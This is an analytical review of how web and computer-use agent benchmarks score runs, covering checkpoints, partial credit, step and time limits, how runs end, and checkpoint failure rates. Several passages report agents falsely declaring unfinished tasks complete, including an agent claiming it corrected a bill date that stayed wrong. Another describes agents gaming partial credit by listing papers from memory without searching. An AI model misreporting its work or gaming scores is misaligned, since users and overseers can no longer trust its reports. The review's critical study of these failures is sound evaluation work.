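Milsom criticises TheAgentCompany for using too few checkpoints. Its tasks often have fewer than three, each worth several points, so the score doesn't show whether the agent failed to find a file, calculated wrongly or saved the result in the wrong place. Some of its verifiers also accept weak evidence, such as the mere existence of a file or a keyword in the trajectory. Milsom's thesis adds 12 wealth-management tasks to the simulated company, with three to five checkpoints each and verifiers that recalculate the figures.

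An agent running GPT-4o earned 8 of 54 points (14.8%) on TheAgentCompany's 12 finance tasks and 24 of 49 (49.0%) on the new ones. It completed none of the old tasks and two of the new. Milsom attributes the higher score to better checkpoints, but the tasks themselves were different, and in the new ones the agent could read local copies of files instead of logging in to fetch them. By these counts, the new tasks don't even divide the credit more finely, with 4.1 points per task against 4.5. (The thesis calls them checkpoints, but its three-checkpoint net-worth task appears in the results as four.)

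The argument that checkpoints help diagnose failures is stronger than the comparison of scores. When asked to add up a client's assets, the agent passed only one of five checkpoints because it never opened the three source files. A developer can see from this that arithmetic didn't cause the failure. With a single checkpoint for the correct total, the same run would have looked like a calculation error.

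Extra checkpoints also widen the gap between partial score and success rate, because each one is another chance both to fail the task and to earn some credit. In the sample that Kerboua and colleagues used to validate their judge, WebArena-Pro's tasks averaged about 2.6 criteria. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol had a partial score of 75.0% on the benchmark, 13 points above its success rate. On KNOWS, which has 25 criteria per task, Comet's gap was 33 to 67 points, depending on the formula. The KNOWS tasks are also harder, so the number of criteria explains only part of the difference.

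*OSWorld 2.0* uses more checkpoints than KNOWS, averaging 27.25 per task. It argues that pass/fail scoring treats an agent that makes no real progress the same as one that misses only a final verification step. Detailed scoring takes a lot of work. Each KNOWS task took an estimated 9 to 18 hours to create, much of it spent writing and correcting verifiers.

When tasks have different numbers of criteria, adding up the points gives too much weight to the tasks with the most criteria. Gill and colleagues had Comet repeat five tasks in Microsoft 365, where it earned 382 of 465 points, compared with 328 in Google Workspace. One task, an event poster, was worth 185 points, while a formal letter was worth 10. Without the poster, Comet would have scored lower in Microsoft 365 than in Google Workspace, 207 points to 228. Averaging the tasks' scores, as KNOWS does in its main results, prevents this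 imbalance between tasks, but it can still occur within a task if the designer writes twenty criteria about fonts and two about facts.

There is probably no best number of checkpoints. Three to five are enough to distinguish finding the inputs, doing the work and delivering the result. Beyond that, a new checkpoint is useful if it can fail when the others pass and a developer would act differently as a result.

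### Making some criteria compulsory

An agent can collect partial credit without doing the task. If it writes down five famous papers from memory instead of searching for them, the titles, authors and years may all be right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, try to prevent this by making some criteria compulsory. Their benchmark has 420 tasks on 108 live websites, and a language model generates a scoring program for each task. The program arranges the criteria in a tree, with single criteria as the leaves and the steps of the task as branches, and marks each node as critical or non-critical. The score of a branch is:

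- 0 if any of its critical parts scores below 1
- otherwise, the average of its non-critical parts
- 1 if all its parts are critical and all score 1

If only "silver" is critical in the laptop example, the order checkpoint scores 0 instead of 0.75. The other two checkpoints still score 1 and 0.5, so the whole run scores 0.50. If the order checkpoint were also critical, the run would score 0. Critical parts earn no credit, so an agent can't build up a score by getting compulsory items right.

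In one CAP task, a scriptwriter wants films about artificial intelligence, reviews, related novels, research papers and video essays, from five different sites. Every paper must have more than 100 citations, and this criterion is critical. The judge opens the pages the agent cites and checks that they support the claim, so even a plausible list of papers from memory, without links, scores 0 for that step.

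Xu and colleagues go further and argue that an agent can't pass by going straight to a page's address, but this seems doubtful. The judge sees the answer and the cited pages, but not the agent's clicks, so it can only infer that the agent sorted the results by citation count. An agent that found the same papers another way and linked to them should pass, and that would be fine for a user. Xu and colleagues also say that an agent can't skip a step because each one supplies the input for the next. That is true of the film reviews, which depend on the choice of films, but the search for papers doesn't depend on any earlier step.

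Snorkel AI, a data company, describes a similar gate in a 2026 benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. An attempt with missing or unreadable files fails before anyone scores its quality.

### Whether partial credit means anything

The best argument for partial scores is that success rates near zero can't distinguish between agents. Six of the seven set-ups on KNOWS completed nothing, yet their SF ranged from 13.6% to 46.7%. Giving Opus 4.7 screenshots nearly tripled its SF but didn't change its success rate. Stronger agents also do a lot of correct work in runs that fail. Kerboua and colleagues report that 375 of 633 failed runs (59.2%) across five coding-agent set-ups on WebArena-Pro earned some partial credit. In one of these runs, the agent collected the data for a sales order from two other applications and filled in the form, but reached the 50-step limit before saving the order.

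CAP's results show how far the two measures can diverge. Xu and colleagues tested browser agents on 198 tasks, most of them in late 2025, and had graduate students do the same tasks with an hour for each:

| | Partial score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 6.0% |
| Students | 35.0% | 10.0% |
| Manus | 23.0% | 8.0% |

Comet had the highest partial score but the lowest success rate. It completed only about four fewer tasks than Manus, which could easily be chance, so these figures don't establish which agent finishes more tasks. Its partial score was 25 points higher than Manus's, well outside the reported variation, so Comet almost certainly got further through the tasks.

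The students' scores suggest treating both columns with caution. Xu and colleagues say that people typically failed by omitting one requirement in a long task. But the students met only 35% of the criteria for complex actions, which is hard to reconcile with a single omission unless one omission often made them fail several criteria. The scores also depend on the judge model. With GLM as the judge, the students' partial score fell to 25.9% and Comet's to 39.3%, though Comet stayed ahead with all five judges. In a check of 100 verdicts, people rejected 4 of the 17 answers that the main judge had passed and accepted none that it had failed.

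The case against partial credit is that it overstates how useful the work is. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found this problem in software development even for complete successes. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 38% of a set of coding issues by automatic scoring, but that this overestimates the agent's ability once reviewers also look for adequate tests, documentation and code quality. Since a verifier can't penalise faults it doesn't check for, Scale AI's *verifier design for cua* (cua stands for computer-use agent) recommends testing each new check on deliberately defective work and confirming that the score drops. Gill and colleagues' slide deck would be a good test piece.

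The value of an unfinished task depends on who has to finish it. A teacher who gets a tidy slide deck without picture credits can add them in ten minutes, and the unsaved sales order needed perhaps one more click. But a partial result can also be worse than nothing. Kerboua and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to email a customer, Leon Green, and sent the message to the wrong address. The agent failed the criterion for the recipient but passed the one for the content, so it still got credit for writing a good email.

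None of these formulas can give a score below zero, so they can't express that kind of harm. In the earlier example, an agent that finds the laptop and then stops meets 2 of the 12 criteria, for an SF of 0.17. The agent that bought a black laptop scored 0.67, even though somebody has to send it back.

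## Time limits, step limits and stopping

An agent that completes only part of a task earns the same partial score whether it gave up, wrongly declared the task finished, or was still working when the harness stopped the run. Each of these problems needs a different fix. The limit can also change the score. On one set of long web tasks, raising the limit from 100 to 200 steps increased the same model's success rate from 44.5% to 76.5%.

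### What each limit measures

A benchmark can limit several things, often at once:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The agent's route, the model's speed, the servers and page loading, all together | 60 minutes per task in *Web$hell* |
| Page-loading time | How long the agent waits for one page | 75 seconds in *Web$hell* |
| Actions or turns | How many decisions the agent can make | 50 browser actions in WebArena-Pro |
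| Tokens | How much the model can process | 40,000 per step for one harness in WebArena-Pro |
| Repeated errors | How long the agent can stay stuck | Stop after five identical failed clicks (invented) |

Whether a run reaches its time limit or its step limit first depends on how many turns it is allowed and how long each one takes. The *Web$hell* experiments of October 2026, which tested a new interface between agents and web pages, gave each run 60 minutes and allowed 50 turns for navigating websites, 100 for web search and 200 for research reports. With 50 turns, the agent runs out of time first only if its turns average more than 72 seconds, so the time limit mainly catches stalled runs. With 200 turns, that threshold drops to 18 seconds, and a slow model could run out of time with many turns left.

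Giving all agents the same number of actions doesn't give them equal resources. Kerboua and colleagues warn that agents with the same 50-step limit differ in token use, speed and how often they look at the page. Running their 300 tasks cost about $800 with Claude Opus 4.7 in one harness and $166 with GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex, though the two models also have different prices.

Time limits and token limits can favour different systems. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured agents on reasoning problems outside the browser. On one set of mathematics problems, a model in the OpenCode harness produced 24.6% fewer output tokens than the same model answering directly, but took 49.6% longer.

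Harnesses also differ in how they count actions. Filling in an address field takes one action in BrowserGym, but an agent that works from screenshots may have to click the field and then type. In *Surfer 2*, a planning model had up to 20 steps on WebArena and a second model had up to 50 for navigation subtasks, so neither number gives the length of a whole run. When the agent reached the 100-step limit on OSWorld's desktop tasks, the harness cleared the agent's memory, left the desktop as it was and let the agent continue.

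### When a slower agent fails

Suppose buying the laptop takes 20 useful actions, and 30% of the agent's actions are wasted on things like missed clicks and wrong pages. The useful actions are then 70% of the total, so the agent needs 20 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 actions. The expected time is

*T* = *n* × *s* ÷ (1 − *w*),

where *n* is the number of useful actions, *s* the average number of seconds per action, and *w* the share of actions wasted. At 12 seconds per action the purchase takes about 343 seconds and fails a 300-second limit, the limit *WebSuite* set for its shopping tasks. At 8 seconds it takes about 229 and passes.

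The agent may make the same choices in both runs. The extra four seconds could come from a slower model, a busy server at the model's provider, or a shop whose pages load slowly. With this amount of waste, the agent can finish in time only if it averages 10.5 seconds or less per action, so the same agent could pass in the morning at 10 seconds per action and fail in the afternoon at 11.

A step limit removes the effect of speed. Both runs would pass with a limit of 50 actions and fail with a limit of 25. Step limits are therefore better for comparing how well agents choose their actions, though a user waiting for the laptop order also cares about time.

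Assuming that agents waste 30% of their actions is not especially pessimistic. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that people took an average of 7.9 steps on WebArena tasks, while two agents took 15.0 and 20.2. If the tasks need only as many steps as people took, 47% and 61% of the agents' steps were unnecessary. These percentages probably overestimate the waste, because some of the extra steps may have been sensible exploration of an unfamiliar site.

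### Failed runs on Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues measured efficiency on Online-Mind2Web by comparing each agent's steps with the number that a human annotator needed:

*E* = (1 ÷ number of successful tasks) × Σ(*S<sub>i</sub>* ÷ *Ŝ<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's number of steps on task *i*, *Ŝ<sub>i</sub>* is the human's, and the sum covers only the tasks the agent completed. A lower score is better. OpenAI's Operator scored 2.6 and took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks, while the other agents scored close to 1.0. Operator explored the sites much more and completed the most tasks. The others tended to commit to one route and got stuck if it was a dead end.

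Failed runs of Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. Xue and colleagues attribute this mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. Task difficulty probably also explains some of the difference, since harder tasks need more steps and agents fail them more often.

The agents also had different step limits. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had 25 steps, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 had 50. Operator ran in OpenAI's own interface, and its runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. Online-Mind2Web counts a task as hard if the human needed at least 11 steps. At Operator's average ratio of agent steps to human steps, an 11-step task takes about 29 steps, which is over the 25-step limit. The limit may therefore have prevented some successes. It also made the agents limited to 25 steps look more efficient, because a run that would have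 succeeded at step 30 was left out of their average.

*WAREX* also set different step limits for its three agents (20, 25 and 30). Different limits may suit each agent, but they make comparisons between agents harder to interpret.

### How many runs a longer limit rescues

More time doesn't help an agent that fails because it is repeating itself. In one *Web$hell* run, the task was to find an old article in a news archive. The comparison agent saw the site's search form only as an unlabelled text box and button, so it pressed "load more" again and again until it had used all its turns. An agent that could see the form's label searched for the article and found it.

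*Search More, Think Less* (2026) found a similar pattern on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. As the limit rose from 50 to 300 steps, the median successful run hardly got longer, while the median failed run always ended almost exactly at the limit. The success rate still rose, which the paper attributes to difficult questions that needed more searching. A longer limit can therefore help some runs succeed, even when most of the extra steps go to runs that still fail.

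*Odysseys*, the source of the result at the start of this section, shows how large the effect can be. *Odysseys* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 long web tasks and counted a success only if the agent met every requirement:

| Steps allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

(The paper also gives the first result as 86 of 200 tasks, which would be 43%.) The rate was still rising at 200 steps, and 14.5% of runs reached that limit. In the largest group of remaining failures, the agent collected plenty of data but ended the run without writing the required summary or spreadsheet.

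Smaller increases in the step limit on easier tasks may have little effect on how agents compare. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared a plain agent with versions with added skills or memory, using tasks from three WebArena sites. Raising the plain agent's limit from 15 steps to 20 and the others' from 10 to 15 improved all of them but left their order largely unchanged. At the higher limits, the plain agent completed 48.6% of tasks and the best of the others completed 47.4%.

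In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research work outside the browser, success rose when agents had 10 tool calls instead of 5, but hardly changed with 15. The paper also plots the share of runs that hit the limit, which fell sharply from 5 to 10 calls and only slightly from 10 to 15, so lack of steps no longer explained most failures.

These experiments suggest that a longer limit helps when agents are still making progress as they reach it, but does little once most good runs have time to finish. For tasks as long as those in *Odysseys*, 100 steps was clearly too few for a strong model.

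The share of runs that reach the limit also gives a rough upper bound on what more time could add. If every run that hit the 200-step limit in *Odysseys* had eventually succeeded, the success rate would have been 91%. *Back to Basics* tested its trained agent on WebVoyager with a limit of 40 actions instead of the planned 100, and 17% of the runs reached that limit. The longer limit could therefore have added at most 17 percentage points to the agent's score, and probably much less. These bounds assume that an agent behaves the same way under a longer limit.

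### Re-scoring finished runs at lower limits

A tester can check how much a limit matters without running the agent again. The harness records when each run met its goal, and the tester recalculates the success rate for lower limits. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts with a 600-second limit and succeeds in five, after 120, 180, 250, 290 and 410 seconds. Its success rate is 50% at 600 seconds, 40% at 300 and 20% at 200. The method can't test longer limits, because nobody knows what a stopped run would have done next.

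*AlphaDiana* ran agents on reasoning problems with a time limit of 9,300 seconds, about two and a half hours, then re-scored the same runs at 17 lower limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one lower limit preserved 99% of the original accuracy. This suggests that the full limit rarely restricted the agents' accuracy, although the result doesn't show how much lower the limit could go.

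The ranking of the systems also stayed the same in all eight groups where it could be compared. However, the comparison covered only limits at which every system kept at least 99% of its accuracy, so the ranking had little room to change.

Step limits can have a large effect on scores. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, scored saved stages of its runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between the lowest limit and the highest, and the ranking of the agents changed as the limit increased. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51.3 points on average, while scores on tasks with articulated objects changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points. A single limit for a mixed set of tasks can therefore be more than enough for some and much too low for others.

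### Telling the agent how long it has

Re-scoring assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a lower limit, which may be false if the agent knows the limit. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OWE-Bench* with long engineering tasks outside the browser. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task and tools but told it that it had either four or eight hours.

With an eight-hour limit, Opus scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges than with a four-hour limit. No run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour aircraft runs finished within four hours. With a four-hour limit, Opus often stopped after about one hour. Re-scoring the eight-hour runs at four hours would have left those 38 scores unchanged and missed most of the effect of the longer limit.

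Models differ in how much of a stated time limit they use. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all the time it had, whatever the limit, while Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of it. GLM-5.3 worked for the same time on the aircraft task, and scored the same, whether it had eight hours or sixteen. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable led by 10 at the full limit.

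The effect may well be smaller for a task such as ordering a laptop, which has a definite end. OWE-Bench's tasks have no pass mark, so an agent can always try to improve its design. Even so, a web benchmark should describe the limit to every agent in the same way and publish the wording.

### Who decides that the run is over

*WebSuite* ends a run automatically when the agent reaches the final page, so it tests only whether the agent can reach the goal. In WebArena-Pro, the agent must end the run itself with a "done" action or a message to the user, or the run continues to the 50-action limit. This also tests whether the agent detects that it has reached the goal.

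Automatic exit, like any check made during the run, can't show what the agent would have done next. An agent that has ordered the right laptop might press "Place order" again because it missed the confirmation message. Automatic exit also requires a verifier that can detect during the run that the goal has been reached. This is easy when the goal is a page address or a database entry, but it doesn't work when the agent has to answer a question at the end.

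A tester can measure both abilities in one run by recording when the goal is first met and letting the agent continue. Here is an invented result for 100 runs:

| Condition for success | Runs that pass |
|---|---|
| The goal was met at some point | 60 |
| The goal was still met at the end | 54 |
| The goal was met at the end, and the agent ended the run | 48 |

In six runs, the agent reached the goal and then undid it. In another six, it left the result intact but kept acting until it reached the limit. With automatic exit, the benchmark would have reported 60% and hidden both problems.

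Some harnesses set a minimum number of steps to keep agents from stopping too early. On OSWorld, *Surfer 2* required at least 15. This gives the agent time to check its work, but on a task that needs only six actions, it also forces nine more, any of which could spoil the result.

### Reporting how runs end

A success rate should come with a count of how the runs ended, because different endings require different repairs.

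| Ending | What to report |
|---|---|
| The harness stopped an unfinished run | Failure at a limit, with the limit, the actions taken and the time |
| The agent declared an unfinished task done | False report of completion |
| The agent gave up on a feasible task | Stopped early, with its stated reason |
| The agent continued after reaching the goal | The action at which it reached the goal, the last action, and whether the goal still held |
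| A page, server or harness failed | Technical failure, listed separately |

For runs that hit a time limit, it also helps to report how much of the time went to the model and how much to loading pages. If pages took 200 of the 300 seconds, a better plan might not have let the agent finish in time. *AlphaDiana* records whether the answer was correct separately from how the run ended, and it labels a run as having exhausted its budget only if there is clear evidence that the run hit a limit. A long run or a timeout in a single tool call isn't enough. By the same rule, a web page that fails to load in 75 seconds is a page failure, and the agent may still have plenty of time to try another route.

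Published totals should include technical failures, even if the tester also gives a success rate without them. They should also include timed-out runs that the tester repeats, as in *EverydayBench*.

Early stops should be counted separately because raising the limit won't fix them. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), coding agents had two to four hours for each step of a long software project. Those that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. SaaS-Bench found false reports of completion in browser work too.

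An agent that keeps working after reaching the goal is easy to miss when the final result is correct. The extra steps still take time and money, and sometimes they make the result worse. On *OWE-Bench*'s aircraft task, some agents kept working after they had produced their best design and submitted a worse one.

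## Failure rates from checkpoint to checkpoint

A count of how runs end doesn't show which part of the task the agents couldn't do. To find that out, a tester can count how many runs pass each checkpoint. Suppose an agent attempts the laptop order 100 times and has to pass four checkpoints in a fixed order:

| Checkpoint | Runs reaching it | Runs passing it | Overall failure rate | Conditional failure rate |
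|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop found | 100 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Silver model in the cart | 90 | 72 | 28% | 20% |
| Shipping form completed | 72 | 36 | 64% | 50% |
| Order placed | 36 | 27 | 73% | 25% |

The overall failure rate at a checkpoint is the share of all 100 runs that don't pass it, including those that never reach it. The conditional failure rate is the share of runs that fail the checkpoint among those that reach it. If *N<sub>k</sub>* runs pass checkpoint *k* and *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of runs at the start, the overall rate is 1 − *N<sub>k</sub>* ÷ *N*<sub>0</sub> and the conditional rate is 1 − *N<sub>k</sub>* ÷ *N*<sub>*k*−1</sub>.

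The overall failure rate can never fall from one checkpoint to the next, because a run that has failed stays in the count, so it is highest at the end even if the last step is the easiest. The conditional rates show that runs mostly fail at the shipping form, which stops half of those that reach it. A developer who looked only at the overall rates might start by improving how the agent places orders instead.

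Multiplying the conditional pass rates gives the success rate: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.27. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each repair would help. If the agent always got through the shipping form, its success rate would double to 54%, while a perfect last step would raise it only to 36%. But the 54% holds only if the 36 runs that now fail at the form would pass the last checkpoint as often as those that already reach it, and they may well do worse.

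### Late checkpoints see a selected group

Runs that reach a late checkpoint have passed all the earlier ones, so they tend to be on easier tasks or websites. Suppose half of the runs take place in simple shops, where the agent passes any checkpoint it reaches 90% of the time, and half in awkward shops, where it does so 50% of the time. Although all four checkpoints are equally hard within each kind of shop, the conditional failure rate falls from 30% at the first to 24%, 19% and 16% at the next three, because most runs in awkward shops fail early.

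So the fall from 50% to 25% in the laptop example doesn't prove that placing an order is easier than filling in the form. Comparisons between agents have the same problem. An agent that often fails at the start may look good at the end, because only its easiest runs get that far. A tester can reduce this bias by comparing two agents only on tasks where both reached the checkpoint, or remove it by starting both from the same saved state.

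Failure rates at later checkpoints are also based on fewer runs. For example, nine failures in 36 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 41%.

Calculating a conditional failure rate requires checkpoints in a fixed order, like the page addresses in WebSuite, where natbot's rate at the shipping form was 7 in 8. In benchmarks that check only the final state, an agent can fail the third checkpoint and pass the fourth, and the scores alone don't show which checkpoints it reached.

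### SaaS-Bench

SaaS-Bench, from May 2026, is one of these final-state benchmarks. Its 23 applications are real open-source business programs, including the accounting package BigCapital and the customer database Twenty CRM. Shi and colleagues filled them with realistic data and reset them before each run. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the 106 tasks, human experts revised them, and only 45% of the drafts passed review.

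All agents ran in the browser-use harness, which gave them the page's structure and a screenshot. They could click, type and keep notes in files, but could not access the databases or the verifier. At the end of each run, the verifier checked the task's checkpoints, mostly by querying the application's database or matching text. It used a judge model for open-ended results such as reports.

| Model | Average steps | Partial score | Task success |
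|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 175 | 43.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 43.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 257 | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 252 | 37.0% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 269 | 34.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 249 | 29.9% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 270 | 27.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 27.1% | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 216 | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 324 | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 155 | 23.3% | 0.9% |

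Three more models attempted only the 74 tasks without images or documents. They had partial scores between 15.8% and 21.5%, and the best of them completed one task.

A success rate of 3.8% is four tasks out of 106, so the success rates are too close together to rank the models. The partial scores separate the models better. Opus 4.7's partial score was 52.9% on software projects but only about 30% on healthcare administration and on business and finance, where the records are more structured and the rules more specialised.

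Models have improved since then. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists an August score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 on a set of desktop tasks, with at most 100 steps per task. But those tasks are much shorter than SaaS-Bench's, so this score doesn't show how Fable 5 would do on SaaS-Bench. SaaS-Bench scores for the models of late 2026 are hard to find.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the checkpoints by their position in the task. For every model, the pass rate fell from the early checkpoints to the middle ones and again to the late ones. Stronger models passed more checkpoints at each stage, but the relative decline was similar. Checkpoints most often failed because the verifier couldn't find the invoice, ticket or other file that the agent should have created. Wrong values and wrong statuses were less common. The researchers conclude that agents often never reach or attempt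 the required operation, and that this is a bigger problem than careless execution, though one of their own cases suggests that this is only partly right.

### A wrong customer and a wrong date

In that task, the agent has to set up a consulting client, Arcturus Digital, in three applications. The client needs a company record and a deal in the customer database, two invoices and a payment in the accounting program, and an event in a ticketing program. The task has 18 checkpoints, worth 33 points in total.

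At step 246, Opus 4.6 opened the accounting package's form for a new customer. The task named a contact person, Elena Vasquez, and the agent entered her first and last names along with the company's name. In this program, that creates a personal customer instead of a company. The display name menu contained only versions of "Elena Vasquez". The agent chose one, saved the form and noted that it had created the customer Arcturus Digital. It then attached both invoices, the payment and a journal entry to this record. At step 311, it opened a balance report, which listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000 outstanding, and took this as confirmation that everything was correct.

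The customer checkpoint was worth 1 point. Four later checkpoints, for the invoices, the payment and the balance, were worth 9 more and also failed, because the verifier looked for these records under the company's name. The wrong customer type therefore accounts for 10 of the 33 points.

Those 10 points are probably the most the agent lost through the mistake, because it could have got the invoices wrong anyway. Three other models created the right type of customer and still made mistakes in the amounts, dates or balance. Opus 4.6 scored 8 points in all, so even with the extra 10 it would have been far from completing the task. It had also left the deal at the wrong stage, for example. Only three of the nine models created the wrong type of customer, although Shi and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across models. Three others apparently never created a customer in the accounts.

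In this case, the verifier reported the invoices as not found, although the agent had created them. Some of the other missing records in the overall count were probably also created, while others are operations that the agent never attempted. A verifier that looked up the invoices by amount as well as by customer could distinguish the two.

In the other case, the agent has to approve an expense claim in a personnel system, enter a bill for $10,350 in the accounts and pay it, then log the work in the customer database. Opus 4.6 scored 16 of 20 points. At step 124, it noticed that the bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March and clicked "Edit Bill" to correct it, but it never checked whether the correction had worked. Forty-one steps later it marked the bill as complete, and at step 210 it reported that the bill was dated 20 March, although the accounts still had 19 March.

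In this case, unlike the first, the wrong date didn't affect later checkpoints. The payment went through and the balance came to zero, because neither depended on the date. The agent's final report seems to describe what it had planned to do instead of what the page last showed. The wrong date alone would have made the run a failure. But Shi and colleagues attribute only one of the two failed checks to a genuine mistake by the agent, so the run might have failed even with the right date.

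### Why late checkpoints fail more often

As with HandsOffBench's subtasks, the decline could come from the growing record of the run, a kind of fatigue, or from earlier errors that carry forward, such as selecting the wrong customer. The late steps may also be harder, or the agent may stop before it reaches them. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs were short because it gave up.

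The paper interprets the similar decline in all models as a sign of a structural limitation in current agents. But all the models faced the same late checkpoints, so they would also show a similar decline if those checkpoints were harder than the earlier ones.

The relation between score and length doesn't settle the matter either. Average scores fell from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on those with the longest runs, but longer tasks also tended to involve more applications and more checkpoints, so length wasn't the only difference. Length was also measured by the number of steps Opus 4.6 took. An agent that goes in circles takes more steps because it is failing, which makes the task look long.

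Some of these causes leave traces in the existing runs, while others need new experiments:

| Possible cause | How to test it | Needs new runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped too early | Check in the trajectory whether it attempted the late step | No |
| Inherited errors | Compare late pass rates in runs that passed and failed the earlier checkpoints on which the step depends | No, but the comparison is biased |
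| Harder late steps | Start the agent just before the late step, from a correct state and with no earlier record | Yes |
| Fatigue | Start from the same correct state, with and without a long record of earlier work | Yes |

In an invented example of the comparison for inherited errors, agents pass an early checkpoint in 50% of runs and a later one that depends on it in 30%. The later pass rate is 55% in runs that passed the early checkpoint and 5% in the others. The later step seems no harder than the early one when its inputs are right, so inherited errors could explain the whole decline. The comparison is again open to selection bias, because the runs that passed the early checkpoint may have been on easier tasks, where the later step was easier too.

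Reordering a task would help to show whether a part fails because it comes late in the run or because it is hard. If the ticketed event doesn't depend on the invoices, half of the runs could start with the event and half with the invoices. Any increase in a part's failure rate when it comes second would be due to its position, and if there is no increase, the part is just hard. Few SaaS-Bench tasks can be reordered this way, because its reviewers favoured tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

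The late decline is good evidence that agents seldom finish long workflows, but until someone runs such experiments, it is weak evidence that length itself is the cause.

### Finding the target and acting on it

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduces WebStep (2026), a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on 10 websites modelled on services such as Gmail, Amazon and Airbnb. The websites record events during the run, so the benchmark can show more than the final state. For example, when the agent clicks in the search box, types a word and presses Enter, the site records a single event, "search".

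Each task has exactly one correct item. The software adds up to three decoys that look right in the list of results but differ in a detail that appears only on the item's own page. In a typical task, the agent must find the women's dress with a two-year warranty and put it in the cart.

The benchmark divides each run into two stages. The first rate is the share of runs in which the agent finds the target, meaning that the correct item is the last one it opened before first attempting a final action, such as adding something to the cart. The second rate is the share of those runs in which the agent then completes the task.

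| Agent | Task success | Found the target | Acted correctly after finding it | Browser actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 31.4% | 43.6% | 55.7% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 31.9% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 32.6% | 46.3% | 50.6% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.9% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent, with GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 86.2% | 19.7 |

The three small agents have nearly the same success rate, but UI-TARS finds the target slightly more often and acts on it less reliably. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* presents this as a difference that is not visible in success rates. The gaps are small, at 2.7 and about 5 percentage points, and Fara and GUI-Owl are practically identical on both measures. Those two differ more in the number of actions they take, with GUI-Owl taking about 50% more than Fara.

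The differences between websites are much larger. On the accommodation site, Fara found the right listing in 51.1% of runs but completed the booking in only 4.3% of those. On the job site, it found the target in 22.2% of runs and never failed after that. An average over all ten sites hides that the agent needs help with checkout on one site and with searching on another.

Decoys make finding the target much harder for most agents. Qwen3.5 found it in 87.1% of tasks without decoys and 53.3% of tasks with three. The rate for OpenAI's agent fell only from 93.4% to 84.2%. That agent also did well on longer tasks. It found the target in 94.4% of tasks whose shortest solution takes one high-level action and 90.8% of those that take nine, but only 69.0% of those that take ten.

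### Why the two rates don't multiply

If success means finding the target and then acting correctly, the product of the two stage rates should equal the success rate, as with the conditional pass rates in the laptop example. For Fara, 0.436 × 0.557 gives 24.3%, but the reported success rate is 31.4%. The product is also lower than the reported success rate for the other four agents.

The likely reason is a rule called "safe pass". Some agents, Fara in particular, often found the right item and gathered the necessary information but never took the final action. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* counts these runs as successes in the overall rate, to avoid penalising an agent for one missing click. If the rate for acting correctly doesn't include them, the success rate must be higher than the product.

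The results for individual sites support this explanation, because there the two rates do multiply to give the success rate. On the mail site, for example, UI-TARS found the target in 71.7% of runs and acted correctly in 96.9% of those, which matches its reported success rate of 69.4% apart from rounding. Across the ten sites, which have 180 tasks each, success rates average about 22% for Fara and about 26% for both GUI-Owl and UI-TARS. These averages are well below the overall results of 31% to 33%, and the gap is largest for Fara, the agent that the rule was meant to help.

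The three agents' success rates may be almost equal partly because of the scoring rule. Without it, Fara seems to be about four points behind the other two. The rule is reasonable for a developer who wants to measure search and judgement, but when it applies, a user who asked for a booking still doesn't have one.

### The first decisive error

The event records can also help locate where a failed run goes wrong. The method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* finds the last state that a successful and a failed run on the same task have in common, then compares what each agent did next. The agent in the failed run may have taken a different route, continued when it should have finished, or finished too soon.

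Among runs that took a different route, the most common first wrong action was opening an item's page, which accounted for 28% to 41% of cases, depending on the agent. GUI-Owl stood out for its use of filters, which made up 24% of its first wrong actions and 65% of the unnecessary actions it took when it should have finished. Agents that finished too soon had mostly skipped opening an item to check it, except GUI-Owl, which had usually skipped a search.

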